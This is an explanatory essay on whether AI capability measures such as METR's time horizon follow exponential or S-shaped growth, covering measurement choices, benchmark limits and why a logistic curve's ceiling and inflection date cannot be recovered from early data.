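# S-Curves in AI Progress and the Difficulty of Forecasting the Next Inflection Point

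## S-curves, inflection points and the measurement of AI progress

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Many growing quantities follow one, and its early stretch looks so much like exponential growth that observers at the time can rarely tell the two apart. Several measures of what AI systems can do have climbed steeply for years, and plans for investment and regulation depend on guesses about when the climb will slow or steepen.

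### Kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period of time. Its doubling time is then constant, and its graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks and the line on the logarithmic scale curves upward. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) discusses a model of AI progress that reaches infinity in this way, whose authors interpret the infinite value as the point where the model breaks down.

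Logistic growth starts out exponential and slows as it nears a ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the curve in 1838 to describe populations:

y = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t0 is the date of the inflection point. The same curve follows from the rule that y grows at the rate r · y · (1 - y/K). While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The table shows one such curve, with a ceiling of 100, r = 1 per year and the inflection point at year 5, next to an exponential curve with the same start.

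| Year | Logistic curve | Gain since the year before | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | – | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 36.8 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 100 |
| 6 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 272 |
| 7 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 739 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 2,009 |

The curves differ by about 5% at year 2, less than the error in most measurements of AI ability, but by a factor of 21 at year 8.

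Strictly speaking, the inflection point is when growth per unit of time stops increasing and starts to shrink. On a logistic curve, it falls at half the ceiling. The yearly gains in the table rise until year 5 and fall after year 6, but percentage growth falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point. On a logarithmic chart, the usual kind in AI forecasting, the logistic curve bends below a straight line from the beginning and shows no turning point at year 5.

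People who write about AI often use "inflection point" loosely to mean any lasting change in the growth rate, upward or downward, which is called a trend break here. A switch from doubling every seven months to doubling every four is a trend break, and it implies nothing about a ceiling. Someone who says that AI "hit an inflection point" in late 2024 usually means that progress sped up, whereas growth on a logistic curve starts to slow at the inflection point.

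S-curves arise where a quantity grows faster as it gets larger, but its growth also uses up something finite. Bacteria in a flask multiply until food runs short. In an epidemic, each infected person infects others until few people can still catch the disease. Owners of a new product prompt their friends to buy it, and sales slow when most of the likely buyers have one.

### The time horizon

Forecasters need a quantity to plot before they can ask which of these shapes AI progress follows. The most widely used is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI system completes half the time. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who worked on the project, said the motive was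 that an ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) covers too narrow a range of difficulty to track progress over many years.

The researchers began with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes just under an hour. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

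The researchers then timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that limits the effect of a few very slow workers. The researchers used their own estimates for 21 tasks that had no human timing.

Next, AI agents attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools and run commands. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance.

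For each model they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

p = σ(β · (log h - log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))

The fit gives two numbers, h and β. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. With a factor of five, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

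The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon marks the task length at which an AI is predicted to succeed half the time, but its chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How far the horizon tracks ability outside such tasks is disputed, and *On the estimation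 and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with that question in mind.

### Three S-curves that people confuse

The fitted curve just described is itself an S-curve, but it plots a single model's success against task length rather than time. Its midpoint is the model's horizon. METR's use of a logistic function at this step has no bearing on whether AI progress is logistic.

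A benchmark score plotted against time is also S-shaped, because the scale is bounded at both ends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, so the test cannot separate them. The score cannot exceed 100%, and errors in the test questions often keep the maximum lower.

Forecasters care about the curve of capability against time, which can keep rising while every benchmark flattens. Under METR's formula, if the time horizon h doubles every seven months indefinitely, log h rises in a straight line and the success rate on one-hour tasks follows an exact logistic curve over time. With the slope from the example above, the success rate climbs from 20% to 80% in about 32 months and then levels off, even though capability keeps growing at the same rate. The curve's inflection point is the month in which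 the horizon passes one hour.

### The measured record

The table gives horizons for models that were at or near the frontier when they came out. The GPT-2 figure is from Kwa and colleagues. Those from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that enlarged the task set to 228 tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

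| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
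| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The increase from two seconds to sixteen hours is nearly fifteen doublings in a little over seven years, or one about every six months. The intervals widen towards the bottom because the task set had few hard tasks left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

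Published estimates of the horizon's doubling time have become shorter. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated it at about seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). They noted that o3 lay above the long-run trend, which hinted that growth had sped up. The January 2026 revision gave about four months (131 days) for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the update has the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finishing tasks that take a person a working week. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 8 if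 every four months, and 10 if every 3.6 months.

There is decent evidence that the trend broke around 2024, but much less that doubling times have kept shortening since. The estimates of seven, four and 3.6 months should not be read as three points on a superexponential curve. The seven-month figure covers everything since 2019, and METR still got 196 days for that whole period after the revision. The four-month figure starts in 2023, and part of the drop came from changing the tasks, since the old set gave 165 days for the same period. The newest estimate uses another new set of tasks, for which most of the human times are estimates, and 3.6 months (about 110 days) lies inside the January interval of 107 to 161 days.

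The slope of the line is nonetheless more certain than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each case, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

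A second measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability, so it can compare models too far apart to share a useful test. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, the top score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

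### Four answers to "what comes next?"

Some researchers expect AI progress to level off, or think it has begun to. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's data and reports a much smaller error than with an exponential fit. It splits capability into base-model ability and reasoning ability, dates the inflection point of base-model ability to just after September 2024, and projects one for reasoning ability in the near future.

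Others expect steady exponential growth. METR uses an exponential as a working description of its data because it has seen no evidence of the growth slowing. This doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue, but a trend that has held through nearly fifteen doublings is a natural default.

A third group expects acceleration because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted a METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic as showing that progress there had already reached twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Epoch AI also found speed-ups on three metrics, but cautions that these metrics are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Acceleration may not last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes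 a single path that is exponential at the speed of human research, becomes superexponential as AI takes over the work, settles into a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally bends into a logistic curve, so each of the first three answers would be correct for part of the path.

The remaining answer is that the data cannot show which of the other three is right. METR itself warns that a logistic curve fitted only to its early part can give wildly different ceilings after small changes in the data. The same doubt applies to an upward bend. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* models progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times, and examines how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. Someone who thinks the data are inconclusive can still put probabilities on the other three answers, but must base them on the causes of progress or the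 history of similar curves, because the fit alone does not separate them.

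## Choosing what the curve should measure

The same AI systems can form an S-curve on one chart and a straight line on another, depending on what the vertical axis measures. Part of the disagreement over whether AI progress is slowing comes from the use of different measures.

### Percentages, hours and logarithms

Because a percentage score can't exceed 100%, steady progress can look like a plateau. Suppose models from four successive years score 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% on a benchmark. The gains shrink from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, which looks like the top of an S-curve, but the number of failures halves every year.

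Statisticians often replace a score s with its log-odds, log(s / (1 - s)), which has no upper limit. Under METR's formula, the log-odds of success on tasks of a given length rise linearly over time if the time horizon grows exponentially. But log-odds still level off if the test contains mistakes. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, which limits the log-odds to about 2.9.

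The time horizon has no built-in maximum, but a forecaster still has to choose whether to plot hours or their logarithm. The table shows a hypothetical time horizon that follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 hours and an initial doubling time of four months.

| Time horizon | Share of ceiling | Hours gained per month | Doubling time at the current growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1% | 0.3 | 4.0 months |
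| 20 hours | 10% | 3.1 | 4.4 months |
| 50 hours | 25% | 6.5 | 5.3 months |
| 100 hours | 50% | 8.7 | 8 months |
| 150 hours | 75% | 6.5 | 16 months |
| 180 hours | 90% | 3.1 | 40 months |

Measured in hours, the horizon grows by more each month than the month before until it reaches 100 hours. By then, its doubling time has already risen from four months to eight, a slowdown that a logarithmic chart shows.

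The logarithmic chart therefore shows a slowdown earlier, though not as early as the table suggests. METR's January estimate of the doubling time had a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 5.3 months. The lengthening doubling time in the table would stay inside that interval until the horizon reached a quarter of its ceiling.

A logarithmic axis can also show a bend where a linear axis in hours shows none. A horizon that gains exactly ten hours every month goes from 10 to 20 hours in one month but takes ten months to go from 100 to 200. Its growth is a straight line when plotted in hours and a steadily flattening curve on a logarithmic axis. Both axes are valid, but "progress is slowing" means smaller monthly gains in hours on the linear axis and a falling percentage growth rate on the logarithmic one.

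### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

A logarithmic chart of the time horizon treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that nobody has shown that doublings are equal in this sense. Lewis argues that saying AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall requires an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of "better", as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter". Existing measures track something related to capability, and the relation may distort the curve's shape.

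In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian looked for this kind of distortion in METR's data, using the results of 26 AI systems on all 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead fit a flexible curve, requiring only that it never fall. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, using item response theory, a technique also used to score standardized tests.

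Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results better on groups of tasks left out of the fit. It beat a version of METR's method on all twelve scores the two statisticians computed, mostly because it did better on systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

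A flat stretch, where tasks get longer but barely harder, can create a false trend break. Even if the ability of AI systems rises at a steady pace, progress appears to speed up while they cross the stretch, because each small improvement adds a lot to the horizon. Progress appears to slow down once they leave it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those now available, which go up to about 30 hours, should keep to the straight line. The next bend in the chart could therefore come from the tasks rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress.

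However, their results are mostly reassuring about the record so far. When they plotted estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons after rescaling (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's fit draws on every task, so a local flat stretch barely changes it. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, and their work gives no reason to think that the flat stretch produced it.

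This does not fully answer Lewis, since the units of the ability scale also come from a statistical model. Lewis makes the same complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. He adds that the 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and the time horizon may come from a measurement flaw they share, in which case their agreement would not confirm it.

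Errors in the human completion times could also bend the curve. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time was robust to several kinds of error in these times, but identified one that the public data cannot rule out. METR may have timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. This error would grow with task length, so it would change the slope of the trend as well as its level, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

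### When the tests run out

METR's fit can locate a model's 50% horizon only if the model fails often enough on long tasks. The January revision raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still a small sample.

Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon and, for simplicity, that all 31 tasks take exactly eight hours. METR's formula then predicts about 20 successes if the 50% horizon is 16 hours, 24 if it is 32 hours, and 27 if it is 64 hours. Doubling the horizon from 32 to 64 hours adds about three successes, and chance alone moves the count by about two.

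Running each task again adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Adding long tasks is the only change that would help much, but they are the most expensive to build and time.

Early in 2026, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 3.6 doublings, or more than fourteen months of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra wrote in March that the tests could hardly distinguish levels of capability in that range. A month later, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

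A test without enough hard tasks can hide a slowdown or an acceleration, and it can also create a false plateau. If three later models all received the same "at least 16 hours" as Claude Mythos Preview and an analyst entered each result as exactly 16 hours, the series would go flat and a logistic curve would fit it very well. The analyst should instead enter such results as lower bounds, which the fitted curve can exceed without penalty.

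### Longer tasks and judgment

METR responded by making its tests harder. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that were more open-ended. The exponential trend continued on tasks where a program can check the answer, but results were weaker on work that calls for judgment.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

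The way developers train models explains part of the gap. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers, and it works best when a computer can check them immediately, as in programming and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, so training on such decisions provides few rewards, and they arrive late.

Press accounts disagree about how weak the results were. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal may not count a borderline result as clearing the bar. Either way, the improvement within a year is some evidence against a standstill.

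Ratings of this kind can rank models, but they have no units, so they cannot show whether improvement is speeding up or slowing down. Nobody can yet fit an S-curve to judgment for this reason. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Horizons also vary widely among tasks that are easy to check. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. For making coffee in a real kitchen, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes. A skill that starts with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than software's but improves at the same rate, doubling every four months, stays about two years behind, and its curve does not bend any sooner.

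According to the note, METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one to two years. This keeps the benchmark useful, but work that stays out of reach for longer has little influence on the trend line, so a plateau in that work would be hard to see on the chart.

Task length may not be the right measure of difficulty outside METR's own tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs. METR's note does not explain the result.

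### Success on real work at OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI does at work. It compares the horizons that benchmarks imply with the length of task that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates the benchmark horizons by converting ECI scores into METR-style horizons.

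For the models the two companies were using, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap keeps widening.

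The table below gives a rough check of the OpenAI half of this comparison. The data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an 18 November report on how coding agents affect the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows. The other rows come from fitting METR's logistic function to those two rates, placing each band of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

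| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without human help, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success without human help, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close enough to Naam's 12, given that it extrapolates from much longer tasks, so it supports his low figure for OpenAI.

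The benchmark figure of 26.7 hours is less reliable. METR's 50% horizons have been about five times as long as its 80% horizons, so 26.7 hours at 80% implies about 130 hours at 50%, or more than three working weeks. METR's November update put recent models at about one working week. If that is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is about eight hours, which is 30 to 40 times the internal figure. This is consistent with Naam's ratio of 33 for matched models and suggests that the ratio of 133 is several times too high. Critics had already objected that the ECI might not be the best basis for his comparison.

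The Google ratios are based on Naam's use of the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a summary that Google published with the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, and that some parts are becoming automated while humans remain involved. These findings are consistent with the ratios, but they concern the speed of research and do not confirm a nine-minute horizon.

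A gap of about 33 times would put real work about twenty months behind the benchmark if both doubled every four months. A constant gap delays every milestone without changing the curve's shape, so Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasting the next trend break.

That claim depends heavily on the success rate he chose. In the table, the 80% horizon grows by only 30% in seven months, a rate at which it doubles in about 19 months. The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months. Measured at 50%, work inside OpenAI has improved at a pace between METR's long-run trend and its recent one. Two bands of tasks and two dates are thin evidence for either rate, but they do show that growth is not slow at every threshold.

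Impossible tasks may explain much of the difference. METR has a successful human attempt for most of its tasks, so it knows those can be done. Nobody filters a researcher's requests this way, so some will fail because the idea was wrong, the data did not exist or the instructions left out something essential.

Suppose that 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible in both months and at every length. Among the remaining tasks, the implied 80% horizon would have grown from 17 minutes to 33, a doubling time of about seven months instead of 19. The gap to the benchmark would shrink by half. If 20% or more of the tasks were impossible, no model could exceed 80% on the full set, and the 80% horizon would level off however capable the models became, producing an S-curve that reflected the task set rather than AI progress. OpenAI has not published the true share, so this reply weakens Naam's case about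 growth more than his case about the present level.

The average success rate at work also depends on the mix of tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. An even mix of the two would give an average success rate of 52%. If researchers moved to a mix of 30% monitoring and 70% inference code, the average would drop to 41%, even if the agents performed just as well on each type of task.

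Something like this shift was under way. In an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI said its researchers were increasingly handing over longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the shift's effect, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

The September report's numbers also depend on estimates and on choices about what to count. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. Counting those successes would have more than doubled the success rate for that band. Someone forecasting full automation should leave them out, but someone forecasting how much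 faster researchers will work should probably include them.

Another reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. The doubled pace of progress that Cotra saw there comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which is still a benchmark index and cannot show how well Anthropic's models do real work. Better evidence may exist, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the material METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants every developer to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. Until Anthropic does, outsiders cannot tell whether his ratios describe the frontier or only two of the companies near it.

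### A checklist for choosing a measure

1. State the outcome in plain words, such as "agents finish week-long research tasks without help", and pick the measure closest to it. If the only precise measure covers something easier, forecast the gap between them separately.
2. Look for a maximum. It may be built into the scale, as with percentages, or come from wrong answer keys and impossible tasks. Choose a success threshold well below it, which usually favors 50% over 80%.
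3. Decide between a linear and a logarithmic axis before looking at the data, and define "slowing" in those units.
4. Check that the label on the axis predicts success in the range where the next few models will fall. If difficulty is flat there, expect a false burst of progress followed by a false slowdown.
5. Count the tasks that the best current model still fails. When only a handful remain, stop reading anything into the newest points, and enter "at least" results as lower bounds.
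6. Hold the tasks, the mix of work and the rule for success constant. If the tasks have to change, run some of the older models on the new ones too.
7. Before calling a bend real, look for it in a measure with different tasks and a different way of scoring them.

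## What data from before the inflection point can show

A logistic curve has three unknowns: the early growth rate r, the ceiling K and the inflection date t0. A forecaster can estimate the growth rate from data well before the inflection point. But even if the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic, a very wide range of ceilings, each with its own inflection date, will fit those data about equally well.

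### Why early data cannot separate the ceiling from the date

The logistic formula is y = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0))). Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and dropping the 1 leaves a plain exponential:

y ≈ K · e^(-r·t0) · e^(rt)

On a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line:

log y ≈ (log K - r · t0) + r · t

The slope of the line gives r. Its intercept gives log K - r · t0, which is one equation for two unknowns, K and t0, so a low ceiling with an early inflection point can produce the same line as a high ceiling with a late one.

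Each doubling of the ceiling K raises the line by log 2. To keep the line on the early data, the inflection point t0 has to move later by (log 2) / r, which is exactly one doubling time.

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a ceiling ten times higher delays the inflection point by only about a year. Someone who trusts that growth rate but has no idea whether the time horizon will level off at 100 hours or at 100,000 hours can therefore still narrow the inflection point to a three-year range.

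### The shortfall rule

A logistic curve is never exactly exponential, and the small difference holds all the information that early data contain about the ceiling. Its size has a simple formula. Let E = K · e^(r(t - t0)) be the exponential that the curve started as. In terms of E, the logistic formula becomes y = E / (1 + E/K), and multiplying out gives y + E · y/K = E. With x for y/K, the share of the ceiling reached so far, the result is

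y = E · (1 - x)

When a logistic curve has reached a fraction x of its ceiling, it is exactly the same fraction x below the exponential it initially followed. The table converts this shortfall into time, again assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Share of ceiling (also the shortfall) | Delay behind the exponential | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 24 months |
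| 5% | 8 days | 15 months |
| 10% | 17 days | 11 months |
| 25% | 45 days | 6 months |
| 50% | 110 days | none |

Eleven months before the inflection point, the S-curve is 17 days behind the exponential trend. At the inflection point it is one doubling behind, which is still less than the uncertainty in some measurements. METR's January interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, from 2.8 to 12 hours, spanned about two doublings. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound.

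A fit to many models can detect a shortfall of less than one doubling, because averaging reduces the random error and because the models share some of the error, since they all take the same tasks. But the shortfall is mostly in the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain.

The rule also lets an analyst use early data to exclude a nearby inflection point. If growth is logistic and the analyst is confident that a horizon of 16 hours is at most 20% below the exponential, the ceiling is at least 80 hours and the inflection point is at least two doublings away, or about seven months. If the analyst can exclude a shortfall of more than 10%, the ceiling is at least 160 hours and the inflection point is at least eleven months away. Halving the smallest detectable shortfall adds roughly one doubling time to the minimum time before the inflection point.

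### Two futures with the same past

Two hypothetical time horizons both start at 3.6 seconds and at first grow tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. One has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other 1,000 hours.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling | Second curve relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 hours | 0.1 hours | 0.1 hours | 0.1% higher |
| 3 | 0.99 hours | 1.00 hours | 1 hour | 1% higher |
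| 3.5 | 3.07 hours | 3.15 hours | 3.16 hours | 3% higher |
| 4 | 9.1 hours | 9.9 hours | 10 hours | 9% higher |
| 5 | 50 hours | 91 hours | 100 hours | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 91 hours | 500 hours | 1,000 hours | 5.5 times |
| 7 | 99 hours | 909 hours | 10,000 hours | 9.2 times |

The two curves match to within 3% for three and a half years. Their inflection points are a year apart, at years 5 and 6, because one ceiling is ten times the other.

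At year 4, the lower curve is a year from its inflection point and 9% below the exponential. An observer could easily attribute this gap to slightly slower growth, because an exponential with a doubling time 1% longer would reach the same value at year 4 and stay within 7% of the curve until then. METR's January interval for the doubling time extended about 20% on either side of the estimate, so an observer would not notice an error of 1%.

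Three perfect measurements, taken at any three dates, would determine all three unknowns of a logistic curve. Statisticians distinguish this structural identifiability, which assumes flawless data, from practical identifiability, which depends on the data available. The curve's ceiling is structurally identifiable from the beginning but practically identifiable only late in the curve.

### What happens when people fit the curve anyway

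Several researchers have generated data from known processes and then tried to recover the curve. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) simulated a contagion spreading between individual agents. They fitted a logistic curve to the running total of cases and refitted it as the outbreak went on. The real inflection point came at about time 20. Until then, the fitted inflection date stayed close to the date of the forecast and moved forward with it. Anyone relying on these fits would have repeatedly predicted an imminent slowdown, and been wrong until the real one approached.

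Fitted ceilings show the same bias, tending to settle at around twice the current level. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so these fits place the inflection point at the present. Any fit that puts the latest data near the middle of the curve therefore warrants caution, including the fit to METR's time horizons in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026).

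Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, describes a similar bias. After fitting between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves over 22 years, he concluded that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow, and that noisy data make this worse.

Sandberg and colleagues cite Constance Crozier's 2020 blog post *Forecasting s-curves is hard*. Crozier picked an S-curve at random, added noise, and animated the best fit as more points arrived. The fit was very bad during the exponential phase. It was still wrong in the nearly straight middle section, with more than 40 points, and matched the true curve only when the data began to level off. These were ideal conditions, since the data came from an S-curve.

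In December 2025, the mathematician John D. Cook quantified this in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*. His curve had a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. He drew 16 random times, added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and planned to repeat the fit a thousand times.

| Data available | Share of ceiling reached | Fitted ceilings (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
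| Up to time -2 | 12% | The software found no solution |
| Up to time 0 | 50% | The software found no solution |
| Up to time 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| Up to time 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Even with the curve at 88% of its ceiling, some fits overestimated the ceiling by 70%. Adding more points narrowed the range in the last two cases but did not fix the first two. Sandberg and colleagues' error maps, which plot how badly the curve fits for every combination of ceiling and date, suggest why the software failed. Early in the process, a large region of combinations fits equally well. Later the region narrows to a long, flat-bottomed trench, where an optimizer has no single lowest point to find. The region closes around one point only when the data cover enough of the curve.

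A reader of Cook's post avoided the software failure by using a Bayesian method, which starts from a rough prior guess and updates it with the data. With 10,000 points from before time -2, the 90% interval for the growth rate was 0.91 to 1.01, but the ceiling and the inflection date were still poorly determined. More measurements from the same stretch of the curve mostly improve the estimate of the growth rate, which was already the easiest of the three to estimate.

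Sandberg and colleagues used a Bayesian method to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve from five noisy points before its inflection point. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. They conclude that knowledge of the underlying process helps.

That is plausible, but this experiment only weakly supports it. The prior treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so its average was 1, the true value. A method that learned nothing from the data would still have produced the correct estimate on average. Supplying the growth rate also raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19. The paper notes that any single trial is much more uncertain than these averages suggest.

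In both Cook's experiment and theirs, the errors had a fixed size of about 5% of the ceiling, which was much larger than the earliest values. METR's errors are closer to a fixed percentage of each horizon, so its early points are more useful for estimating the growth rate. They are no more useful for finding the ceiling, because the shortfall from exponential growth at those points is close to zero.

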